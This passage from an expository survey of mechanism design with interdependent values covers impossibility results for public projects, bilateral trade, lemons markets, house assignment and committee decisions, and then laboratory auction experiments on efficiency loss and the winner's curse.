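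When the test fails, public projects are worse than auctions. Submodularity over signals (SOS) guarantees a ratio of 4 in a single-item auction, but here it guarantees nothing useful, even if all values are linear. Suppose two residents have signals of 0 or 1, and the total values of projects A, B and C are as follows, apart from a few pennies:

| Signals (s_1, s_2) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
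| **(0, 0)** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **(0, 1)** | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| **(1, 1)** | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |

From each row to the next, one resident's signal rises, and almost all of the benefit goes to the other resident. The resident whose signal rises gains only 6 pennies if the town builds A, 3 if it builds B and 2 if it builds C. A truthful rule without a lottery therefore can't switch from A to B or from B to C as a signal rises, though efficiency requires both switches. It can pick the best project in at most one of the three rows. A universally truthful rule is a lottery over rules of this kind, so in some row it picks the best project with probability at most 1/3. Cohen and colleagues extend the example to m projects and show that no universally truthful rule guarantees a better ratio than m, which the town could achieve by choosing a project at random.

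They leave open whether a lottery that is truthful only on average over its coin tosses could do better, but in this example it could. The town can give the best project a ½ chance and divide the other half so that, whatever the residents report, a higher signal adds 4 pennies on average to its owner's value. At (0, 0), for instance, A and C would each get a ½ chance. Suitable payments can then make each resident indifferent between all reports. The ratio is 2, however many projects the example has.

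The random-sampling auction fails for public projects because residents who only supply information still use whatever the town builds, so they have a reason to lie. It works if the town can exclude people from what it builds, as it can with a swimming pool or a cinema. The town picks the informants by coin toss as before and excludes them. The ratio is again 4 if values are separable and satisfy SOS. The informants must be excluded from every project, because someone barred from the pool but not from the library would misreport what they know about the pool to get the library built.

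The problem is therefore harder because of sharing, but excluding residents can do worse than choosing a project at random. In the last row of the table, the town builds C only if it excludes resident 1 and admits resident 2, which happens a quarter of the time. Choosing at random would build C a third of the time and exclude nobody. The guarantee of 4 is better than that of a random choice only if there are at least five projects.

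### Bilateral trade

In bilateral trade, a seller owns an item that one buyer may want. The seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays (budget balance), and both must be willing to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that these conditions generally rule out full efficiency even with private values. A well-chosen fixed price still achieves a constant fraction of the highest possible average welfare.

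With interdependent values, the conditions can rule out all trade if they must hold ex post. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a buyer who has no signal and a seller whose signal x is uniform between 0 and 1. The item is worth x + 0.1 to the seller and 10x to the buyer. At x = 0, it is worth 0.1 to the seller and nothing to the buyer, so no price suits both. Truthfulness requires that the chance of a sale never rise with x, because a higher x makes the item more valuable to the seller. Since there is no sale at x = 0, there can't be one at any other signal. The seller always keeps the item, and welfare averages 0.6, compared with slightly more than 5 under the efficient rule.

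A fixed price of 1.1 almost achieves efficiency if the conditions need to hold only on average. The item is never worth more than 1.1 to the seller, who therefore always accepts. The buyer learns nothing from the seller's acceptance, expects an item worth 5, and accepts too, so average welfare is 5. The buyer overpays whenever x is below 0.11. If an outsider paid the seller 1.1 and gave the buyer the item for free, the same trades would happen and neither side would regret them. A rule that always gives the buyer the item doesn't depend on reports, so truthfulness alone isn't the obstacle.

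Dobzinski and colleagues therefore use Bayesian truthfulness and let each side's participation be worthwhile on average. They assume independent signals and values that are a sum of two parts, one for each signal. Their approximation ratios compare average welfare, because no prior-free rule gives a good guarantee here. The results depend on how much of each person's average value comes from their own signal. If β is this share for the buyer, the guarantees are:

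| Seller's value depends on | Buyer's value depends on | Ratio that some mechanism guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| **Own signal only** | Own signal only | A constant |
| **Own signal only** | Both signals | 4/β, or 5.5 under single-crossing |
| **Buyer's signal only** | Both signals | 1 + 1/(1 − β) |
| **Buyer's signal only** | Seller's signal only | 2 |
| **Both signals** | Seller's signal only | No constant |
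| **Both signals** | Own signal only | No constant, even under single-crossing |

Trade is difficult when one party's agreement to a price makes the other less willing to trade. If the buyer accepts, the buyer's signal is probably good, so the seller has more reason to keep the item. If the seller accepts, the buyer has reason to suspect that the seller's signal is bad. The mechanisms that work avoid these inferences. For example, when the seller's value depends only on the buyer's signal, there may be a price that the buyer accepts whatever their signal, so the seller learns nothing from the acceptance.

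The last row shows how much budget balance matters, since under single-crossing an auctioneer who could add money would achieve full efficiency. A similar construction works even if the seller has no information. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer with probability 1/10, 100 with probability 1/100, and so on up to 10^200, and otherwise nothing. It is always worth a tenth as much to the seller, who doesn't know its value. On average, it is worth 20 to the seller and 200 to the buyer. But if the seller offers it for 20, only buyers who value it at 100 or more will accept, and in those cases it is worth about 1,800 to the seller on average. Higher prices lead to the same problem until trade is extremely rare. Without outside money, no mechanism can achieve more than a fifth of the average value under efficient allocation, whereas an outsider could achieve all of it by paying the seller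 20 and giving the buyer the item for free. Values that range up to 10^200 are far from any real market.

More ordinary valuation functions allow better guarantees. If values are linear and signals are uniform, either leaving the item with the seller or setting a price of half the buyer's average value achieves a ratio of 5. For polynomials of degree k, the same approach achieves 1 + (k + 1)², and no mechanism can guarantee a ratio better than k. For example, suppose the item is worth x³ to the seller and 3x³ to the buyer. At any price p up to 1, only sellers who value the item at p or less will sell. Their average value is ¼p, so the item is worth ¾p to the buyer on average, and the buyer refuses. No other mechanism can produce any trade either, although the buyer always values the item three times as much as the seller does.

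### Markets for lemons

George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for used cars, in which a bad car is a "lemon". Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, ask how severe the collapse can be when the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. They compare the gains from trade in the worst equilibrium with those under efficient trade. Gains from trade are the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's when the item changes hands. This measure is stricter than welfare, which counts the seller's value even if nothing is sold. They consider sequential equilibria, in which the buyer must respond sensibly even to prices that no seller is expected to ask.

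In the basic model, an item of quality q is worth a_S × q to the seller and a_B × q to the buyer. Each person knows how much they care about quality, and the seller also knows something about q. Suppose a_S and a_B are uniform between 0 and 1, q is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the seller knows q. Whether quality is high or low, the seller would like to signal that it is high by asking a high price. In one equilibrium, the buyer believes quality is high only if the price is at least 1.96. Sellers whose value is from 1 to 1.91 all ask 1.96, and only about 2% of buyers accept. This equilibrium still achieves two thirds of the possible gains.

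Trade can achieve almost none of the possible gains if bad news is rare. Let a_S and a_B be uniform between ½ and 1 and q between 0 and 1, and suppose the seller learns only whether q is below some threshold t, which would be bad news. In one equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anyone willing to sell has had bad news. A seller with good news then can't get an acceptable price and leaves the market, which confirms the buyer's assumption. The remaining trades achieve ¾t² of the possible gains, which is less than 1% if t = 0.1.

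Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that, under their assumptions, the worst equilibrium can't be arbitrarily bad unless the worst news is rare. If the seller receives the worst possible news with probability π and the buyer has no information about quality, every equilibrium achieves at least

π²/(4e)

of the possible gains. The proof considers a seller who has received the worst news. Whatever the buyer infers from the price, they can't value the item at less than they would if they knew this news. The seller can therefore earn at least as much as in a private-value market where both know it. One factor of π appears because the proof counts only these sellers' profits, and the other because the item may be worth much less after bad news.

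If the buyer also has information, the bound includes a further factor for the probability of the buyer's best news. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1 or 3, only the buyer knows which, and a_B is uniform between 1 and 2. A seller with a_S = 1 values the item at 2 on average but would gain nothing by asking 3, because a buyer would pay 3 only if quality is 3, and the item is then worth 3 to the seller too. The seller's best price is 4½.

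The same bound holds if the buyer makes the offer, and a similar one holds if a coin toss decides who does. The theorem requires a_S and a_B to be independent draws from the same log-concave distribution, such as a uniform or normal one. Quality must be no more spread out, in a precise sense, than an exponential variable with the same mean, and each person must have finitely many signals that rank consistently from bad news to good. Values can also include a private additive part, but the bound is then multiplied by another factor, which shrinks if this part offsets the taste for quality. Earlier work by others shows that no useful guarantee is possible without some restriction on the information. The guarantee is also small, at about 2.3% of the possible gains if bad news is as likely as good.

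### Assigning houses without money

Some allocation problems rule out payments between participants. *Efficient Assignment with Interdependent Values* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2012) considers n people who each receive one of n houses. The motivating case is school choice, where parents learn about schools from one another. The paper requires only Pareto efficiency, meaning that no reassignment would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This is easy to achieve with private values, because people can choose in a fixed order from the remaining houses and nobody gains by lying.

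It becomes impossible if values are interdependent and the rule must be ex post truthful. Suppose two people share out houses a and b, and person i prefers a to b by

u_i = ¾s_i + ¼s_j − ½,

with signals between 0 and 1. A negative u_i means that person i prefers b. Consider five combinations of signals:

| Signals (s_1, s_2) | Person 1 prefers | Person 2 prefers |
|---|---|---|
| **(0.6, 0.4)** | a | b |
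| **(1, 0.4)** | a | a |
| **(1, 1)** | a | a |
| **(0.4, 1)** | a | a |
| **(0.4, 0.6)** | b | a |

At (0.6, 0.4), person 1 must get a and person 2 must get b. From each row to the next, only one person's signal changes, and that person prefers a in both rows. Their chance of getting a must stay the same, or they would report whichever signal gave them the better chance. The assignment is therefore the same in every row, but in the last row each person has the house that the other wants.

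Payments would solve this problem, much as in the generalised Vickrey auction. The person with the higher signal could get a and pay the other person's report minus ½, or receive money if this amount is negative. The earlier result that only constant rules are ex post truthful, even with payments, required each person to have several signals, but one signal each is enough without payments.

Che and colleagues prove that Pareto efficiency and ex post truthfulness conflict for any number of people if preferences vary enough with the signals. The conflict persists however small the effect of people's signals on one another's preferences. With two people and two houses, only a constant assignment is ex post truthful if both houses must be assigned. With three people and three houses, a rule could always give house c to person 3 and use person 3's signal to decide who gets a and who gets b. This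 rule is truthful because person 3 doesn't care who gets a and b, but it isn't always efficient, and person 3 could lie as a favour to one of the others. Under slightly different assumptions, requiring also that no pair of people can gain by lying together leaves only constant assignments.

The two-person conflict disappears under Bayesian truthfulness if signals are independent and uniform. Each person names a house, and a fair coin decides who gets it if both name the same one. Naming a instead of b raises a person's chance of getting a by ½, whatever the other person does, so each names a if their signal is above ½. The result is always Pareto efficient. When the signals are (1, 0.4), person 2 names b and gets it, but would have named a if they had known person 1's signal.

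When the two people differ, the coins may have to be biased. Suitable biases exist if single-crossing holds and preferences are congruent. Congruence means that, at the pair of signals that makes both people indifferent between the houses, they would not both strictly prefer the same house if each knew only their own signal. Che and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to more people.

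### Collective decisions without money

A committee that can't use payments has even fewer truthful rules to choose from, because its decision affects every member. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, consider two members who decide whether to approve a risky project. Rejecting it is worth 0 to both, and approving it is worth s_i + βs_j to member i, where s_i and s_j are the members' signals, each between −1 and 1. If β is strictly between 0 and 1, the only ex post truthful rules ignore both reports.

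Suppose β = ½ and the committee approves the project if both members' values, as computed from their reports, are positive. If the signals are 0.1 and −0.1, the project is worth 0.05 to member 1 and −0.05 to member 2, so honest reports lead to rejection. By reporting 0.4, member 1 raises member 2's computed value to 0.1 and gets the project approved. Letting member 1 decide alone doesn't solve the problem, because member 1 would sometimes want to change the decision after learning member 2's signal.

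The rule works when β = 0, because a member's report doesn't affect the other's computed value, and when β = 1, because the members always agree. Feng and colleagues prove that even a slight departure from both extremes can lead to impossibility, with any number of members and alternatives. Their theorem requires that whenever some members are indifferent between two alternatives, another member's information can break the tie for one of them, and that these two members don't agree about the alternatives in every nearby situation. The theorem doesn't cover house allocation with three or more people, because people don't care which houses the others get.

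Payments can recreate either extreme. Suppose β = ½ and, whenever the committee approves the project, it charges each member half of the other's report. Each member's net value is then their own signal, so both report truthfully if approval requires both to agree. If the committee instead pays each member half of the other's report, both value the project at s_1 + s_2 and report truthfully under the efficient decision rule.

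Without money, two kinds of exception remain. Non-constant rules can be truthful if signals take only a few separate values, as when members know only whether their news is good or bad. Lotteries can also help when there are three alternatives, though not when there are two. Feng and colleagues add an alternative that lowers each member's payoff by 1. If the committee approves the project with probability (4 + 2r_1 + 2r_2)/11 and chooses the harmful alternative with probability (r_1² + r_1r_2 + r_2²)/11, where r_1 and r_2 are the reports, then honesty is optimal for each member at every combination of signals. The risk of the harmful alternative deters members from misreporting to change the chance of approval, but unlike a payment, it destroys value.

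## What have laboratory auctions shown about the loss of efficiency?

The theorems describe outcomes when bidders play an equilibrium, but real bidders may not. After an ordinary sale, it is hard to tell whether the item went to the bidder who valued it most, because nobody observes what it was worth to the losers. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the signals and sets the valuation functions, and so knows each bidder's value and can check.

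When the wrong bidder wins, the rules may be such that even perfectly rational bidders would have produced that result. Some bidders may also have fallen for the winner's curse and bid too much, or someone may have bid carelessly. Experiments differ in how well they can separate these causes.

### Three bidders at a round table

Kirchkamp and Moldovanu (2001), in *An experimental analysis of auctions with interdependent valuations*, compared the English auction with the second-price auction in six sessions, with 96 subjects in all. Subjects bid in groups of three, as if sitting around a table. Each received a signal between 0 and 100, and the item was worth

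v_i = s_i + α × (the signal of i's right-hand neighbour).

Subjects always knew the weight α, which ranged from 0.3 to 2. In both formats, a price clock rose until the bidder stopped it. In the English auction, subjects could see when their rivals stopped.

Suppose α = ½ and bidders 1, 2 and 3 have signals of 24, 0 and 16. Bidder 1's neighbour is bidder 2, bidder 2's is bidder 3, and bidder 3's is bidder 1. The values are then 24, 8 and 28, so bidder 3 should win. In the second-price equilibrium, everyone bids (1 + ¾α) times their signal. The bids are 33, 0 and 22, so bidder 1 wins.

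In the English auction, bidder 2 quits at once. Bidder 1 now knows the item is worth 24 to them, and quits at 24. Bidder 3 reasons that if bidder 1 is about to quit at price p, bidder 1's signal must be p, which makes the item worth 16 + ½p to bidder 3. This is more than p until p reaches 32, so bidder 3 is still in when bidder 1 quits, and wins.

If α is below 1, the English auction has an equilibrium in which the right bidder always wins. In the second-price auction, the right bidder wins in a fraction 1 − α/2 of cases. The last column below follows from Kirchkamp and Moldovanu's formulas for revenue and profit.

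| α | Right winner, English | Right winner, second-price | Welfare lost, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 100% | 85% | 1.3% |
| **0.5** | 100% | 75% | 3.2% |
| **0.9** | 100% | 55% | 8.5% |

The second-price auction's mistakes are frequent but cheap, since the wrong bidder tends to win when the values are close.

To find out whether the auction rules caused the losses, Kirchkamp and Moldovanu split the auctions into two groups. In "simple" cases, the bidder with the highest signal also has the highest value, so both formats should succeed, and any failure must come from the bidders. In "hard" cases, someone else has the highest value, and the second-price auction should always fail. Both formats had similarly high efficiency in simple cases. In hard cases, the bidder with the highest value did not always win the English auction, but did so considerably more often than in the second-price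 auction. When α was ½, the English auction was more efficient overall in all six sessions, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if the formats were equally good.

Subjects achieved this without closely following the equilibrium strategy. Once one bidder has quit, the bidder whose value depends on the quitter's signal can calculate what the item is worth. Subjects in this position responded almost exactly as they should to the quitter's price, but only two thirds as strongly as they should to their own signal. The other remaining bidder has to infer the signal of a rival who is still bidding, as bidder 3 did above. Subjects in that position responded to both their own signal and the quitter's price with less than a fifth of the predicted strength. When the wrong bidder won, it was usually because one of these subjects had quit too early.

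The English auction can often allocate the item efficiently despite this. If the bidder with the harder task gives up on inference and stays in up to the highest value the item could have, the right bidder still wins in a share (1 + α)/2 of cases. That is more often than in the second-price auction whenever α is above ½. When α is 0.9, the right bidder wins 95% of the time in the English auction and 55% of the time in the second-price auction.

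Theory also predicts that the seller earns the same revenue in both formats, so bidders bear the whole loss of efficiency in the second-price auction. The experimental results were consistent with this. Revenue was 5% above the prediction in the English auction and 6% above it in the second-price auction, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and bidders earned more in the English auction.

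In *Interdependent Value Auctions with Insider Information*, Choi, Guerra and Kim (2018) reached a similar result with a different kind of asymmetry. Insiders know exactly what the item is worth to them, while outsiders know only the private part of their value. The second-price auction is inefficient because the two groups use different bidding strategies, while in the English auction outsiders can learn from when others drop out. The experiment confirmed the main predictions, although some subjects bid naively.

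### Private and common values together

Each bidder at the round table had one signal, so an efficient auction existed. But when bidders have private information about both a shared value and their own costs, theory rules out full efficiency if signals are independent. Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, worked out how such bidders should behave. In their model, each bidder has a private cost and an estimate of the item's common value, which is the average of all the estimates. The winner gets this average minus its own cost.

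Suppose firm 1 has an estimate of 300 and a cost of 40, and firm 2 has an estimate of 240 and a cost of 20. The average estimate is 270, so the item is worth 230 to firm 1 and 250 to firm 2. But each firm can base its bid only on its own estimate and cost. Its estimate makes up half of the average, so firm 1's information contributes 150 − 40 = 110 to its value, and firm 2's contributes 120 − 20 = 100. Firm 1 therefore bids more and wins, even though the item is worth more to firm 2 and neither firm has made a mistake.

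More competition raises efficiency. If the same two firms are among six, each estimate makes up only a sixth of the average. Firm 1's information now contributes 50 − 40 = 10 and firm 2's contributes 40 − 20 = 20, so firm 2 outbids firm 1. Efficiency also rises if the auctioneer publishes what it knows about the common value, because private estimates then matter less. Goeree and Offerman calculate that a seller who can either find more bidders or release information should look for bidders.

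Goeree and Offerman (2000), in *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, tested equilibrium predictions in first-price auctions with paid subjects. More bidders and less uncertainty about the common value both raised efficiency and revenue. Publishing good information also raised efficiency, but by less than predicted. The bids were best fitted by a model in which some bidders fall for the winner's curse and everyone's decisions are noisy. Even so, subjects weighed their private and common-value information much as rational bidders would, and efficiency was close to the predicted level.

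The winner's curse caused little loss of efficiency, which may seem surprising. *Valuation Structure in First-Price and Least-Revenue Auctions* also reports that inexperienced subjects in such auctions tend to bid above the break-even point.

 

That paper also describes these auctions as tending to be inefficient, but overbidding need not be the reason. A naive firm values the item using its own information and assumes that its rival's estimate is average. If the average estimate is 250, firm 1 thinks the item is worth 150 + 125 − 40 = 235, and firm 2 thinks it is worth 120 + 125 − 20 = 225. The gap is still 10, and firm 1 still wins. When all bidders are equally naive, the curse makes the winner pay the seller more but doesn't change who wins. It affects efficiency only if some bidders are more naive than others, and it can even improve it. In this example, if only firm 2 were naive, it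 could win, which would be the efficient outcome.

### Isolating the curse

Turocy and Cason (2015) designed an experiment in which the curse would show up in the bids. They ran first-price and second-price auctions that ranged from private values to the wallet game, and chose the valuation functions so that rational bids would be the same throughout. To see how this is possible, let two bidders have values

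v_i = (1 − w)s_i + w s_j,

with independent signals between 0 and 100 that average 50. The equilibrium second-price bid, which assumes a tie, is then s_i for every w. A naive bidder instead expects the rival's signal to be 50 and bids (1 − w)s_i + 50w. If w = ½, a naive bidder with a signal of 20 bids 35, and one with a signal of 80 bids 65. Any change in bids as w rises is therefore a departure from equilibrium.

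Turocy and Cason found that bids changed with the degree of interdependence, which gives some support to the theory that bidders are cursed. However, revenue was highest at intermediate levels of interdependence, which neither that theory nor the rational equilibrium predicts. The design isolates a mistake in bidding but not the welfare lost because of it, since if all bidders were equally naive, the winner would again be the same as if all were rational.

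### How much of the loss is noise?

A private-value auction can serve as a control, because its efficient equilibrium requires no inference about rivals. Noussair and Seres (2017), in *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions*, included one in an experiment with 166 students at Tilburg University. Two students and a computer competed in each second-price auction. In most sessions, the item was worth

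x_i + ½(y_i + y_j)

to student i, who knew x_i and y_i but not y_j. The computer's value was usually too low to win. In the control sessions, the item was worth just x_i.

Some sessions also let the two students form a cartel. They could chat before holding a private auction for the right to bid against the computer. The higher bidder paid the other student the lower of their two bids. The table gives the welfare lost as a share of the highest possible welfare, for the control sessions and those where y ranged from 0 to 800. Noussair and Seres calculated each prediction from the signals that students actually drew.

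| Values | Cartel | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private only** | Allowed, none formed | 0% | 5.5% |
| **Private and common** | Banned | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| **Private and common** | Allowed, none formed | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| **Private and common** | Formed | 2.9% | 11.7% |

These percentages look small partly because the common part of the value goes to whichever student wins. With both kinds of value, choosing the winner at random would lose only about 8%. The observed loss of 5.1% is nearly two thirds of that, whereas rational bidders would have lost a third of it.

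The rules cause no loss with private values, so all of the 5.5% loss comes from the students' errors. Such errors make it hard to detect the loss that the rules cause when values are not private. The losses in the first two rows are roughly 36 and 44 coins in the experimental currency, a gap of 8, while theory predicts a gap of 22. The comparison is rough because most students joined cartels when they could, and those who declined may have bid differently from the rest.

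Cartels lost more efficiency than choosing between the two students by coin toss would have. In theory, cartels should make the outcome more efficient, because the private auction reveals something about the other student's signals. But cartels sometimes sent the wrong student to bid, and these mistakes outweighed the benefit of sharing information.

### What this means for the theorems

An experiment tests only one or two mechanisms, so an efficiency loss in the laboratory can't prove that no better mechanism exists. Full efficiency wouldn't refute the impossibility theorem either, since subjects might report honestly even when lying would earn them more. Kirchkamp and Moldovanu ran some rounds with α above 1, where single-crossing fails and no mechanism has an efficient equilibrium. Efficiency fell as α rose, but those rounds show only how the two tested formats perform.

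Goeree and Zhang (2012), in *Inefficient Markets*, use Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem to argue that market prices can't reveal all the traders' information. If prices did, the common value would simply add a known constant to everyone's private value, and trade would be efficient, which the theorem rules out. In their laboratory markets, adding a common value reduced allocative efficiency by 28% on average, as they had predicted.

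Experiments can test whether people behave enough like equilibrium bidders for the theorems to be a useful guide. The evidence is fairly favourable for comparisons between formats and for the effects of competition and information. It is weaker for exact levels of efficiency, because ordinary bidding errors can reduce efficiency as much as the conflict between efficient allocation and truthful bidding does. None of these experiments tested the generalised Vickrey auction or the random-sampling auction, whose guarantees assume that bidders recognise truthful bidding as their best reply. The students' losses with private values suggest that some bidders would not recognise this, even where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

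### Why field data rarely settle the matter

Outside the laboratory, researchers see bids but not signals, and the same bids can fit very different values. Suppose two bidders bid 12 and 9 in a second-price auction. Three of the valuation functions used earlier explain these bids equally well:

| Valuation function | Equilibrium bid | Signals | Values | Who should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v_i = s_i** | s_i | 12 and 9 | 12 and 9 | The higher bidder |
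| **v_i = s_i + ½s_j** | 1½s_i | 8 and 6 | 11 and 10 | The higher bidder |
| **v_i = s_i + 2s_j** | 3s_i | 4 and 3 | 10 and 11 | The lower bidder |

With suitably scaled signals, all three functions predict the same distribution of bids, so watching more auctions of this kind doesn't help tell the three apart. Goeree and Offerman quote a survey by Laffont, who concluded that researchers generally can't determine from theory which model applies, and that most empirical studies involve both private and common elements.

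The number of bidders can help show whether values are interdependent. In a first-price auction with independent private values, bidders bid more aggressively when they face more rivals, while with a common value, more rivals can make them more cautious. But attractive items also tend to draw more bidders, which can hide the effect. Even clear evidence of interdependence would not identify the bidder with the highest value in any given sale.

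Outside the laboratory, later events usually reveal only part of what researchers need to measure lost efficiency. An oil field's output eventually shows how much the winner found, but not what a losing firm with different costs would have earned from it. Researchers can estimate the missing values by assuming that bidders played an equilibrium and inferring their values from their bids. They can then measure the loss caused by the auction rules, but only by assuming that bidders avoid the winner's curse and the careless bids found in laboratory experiments.
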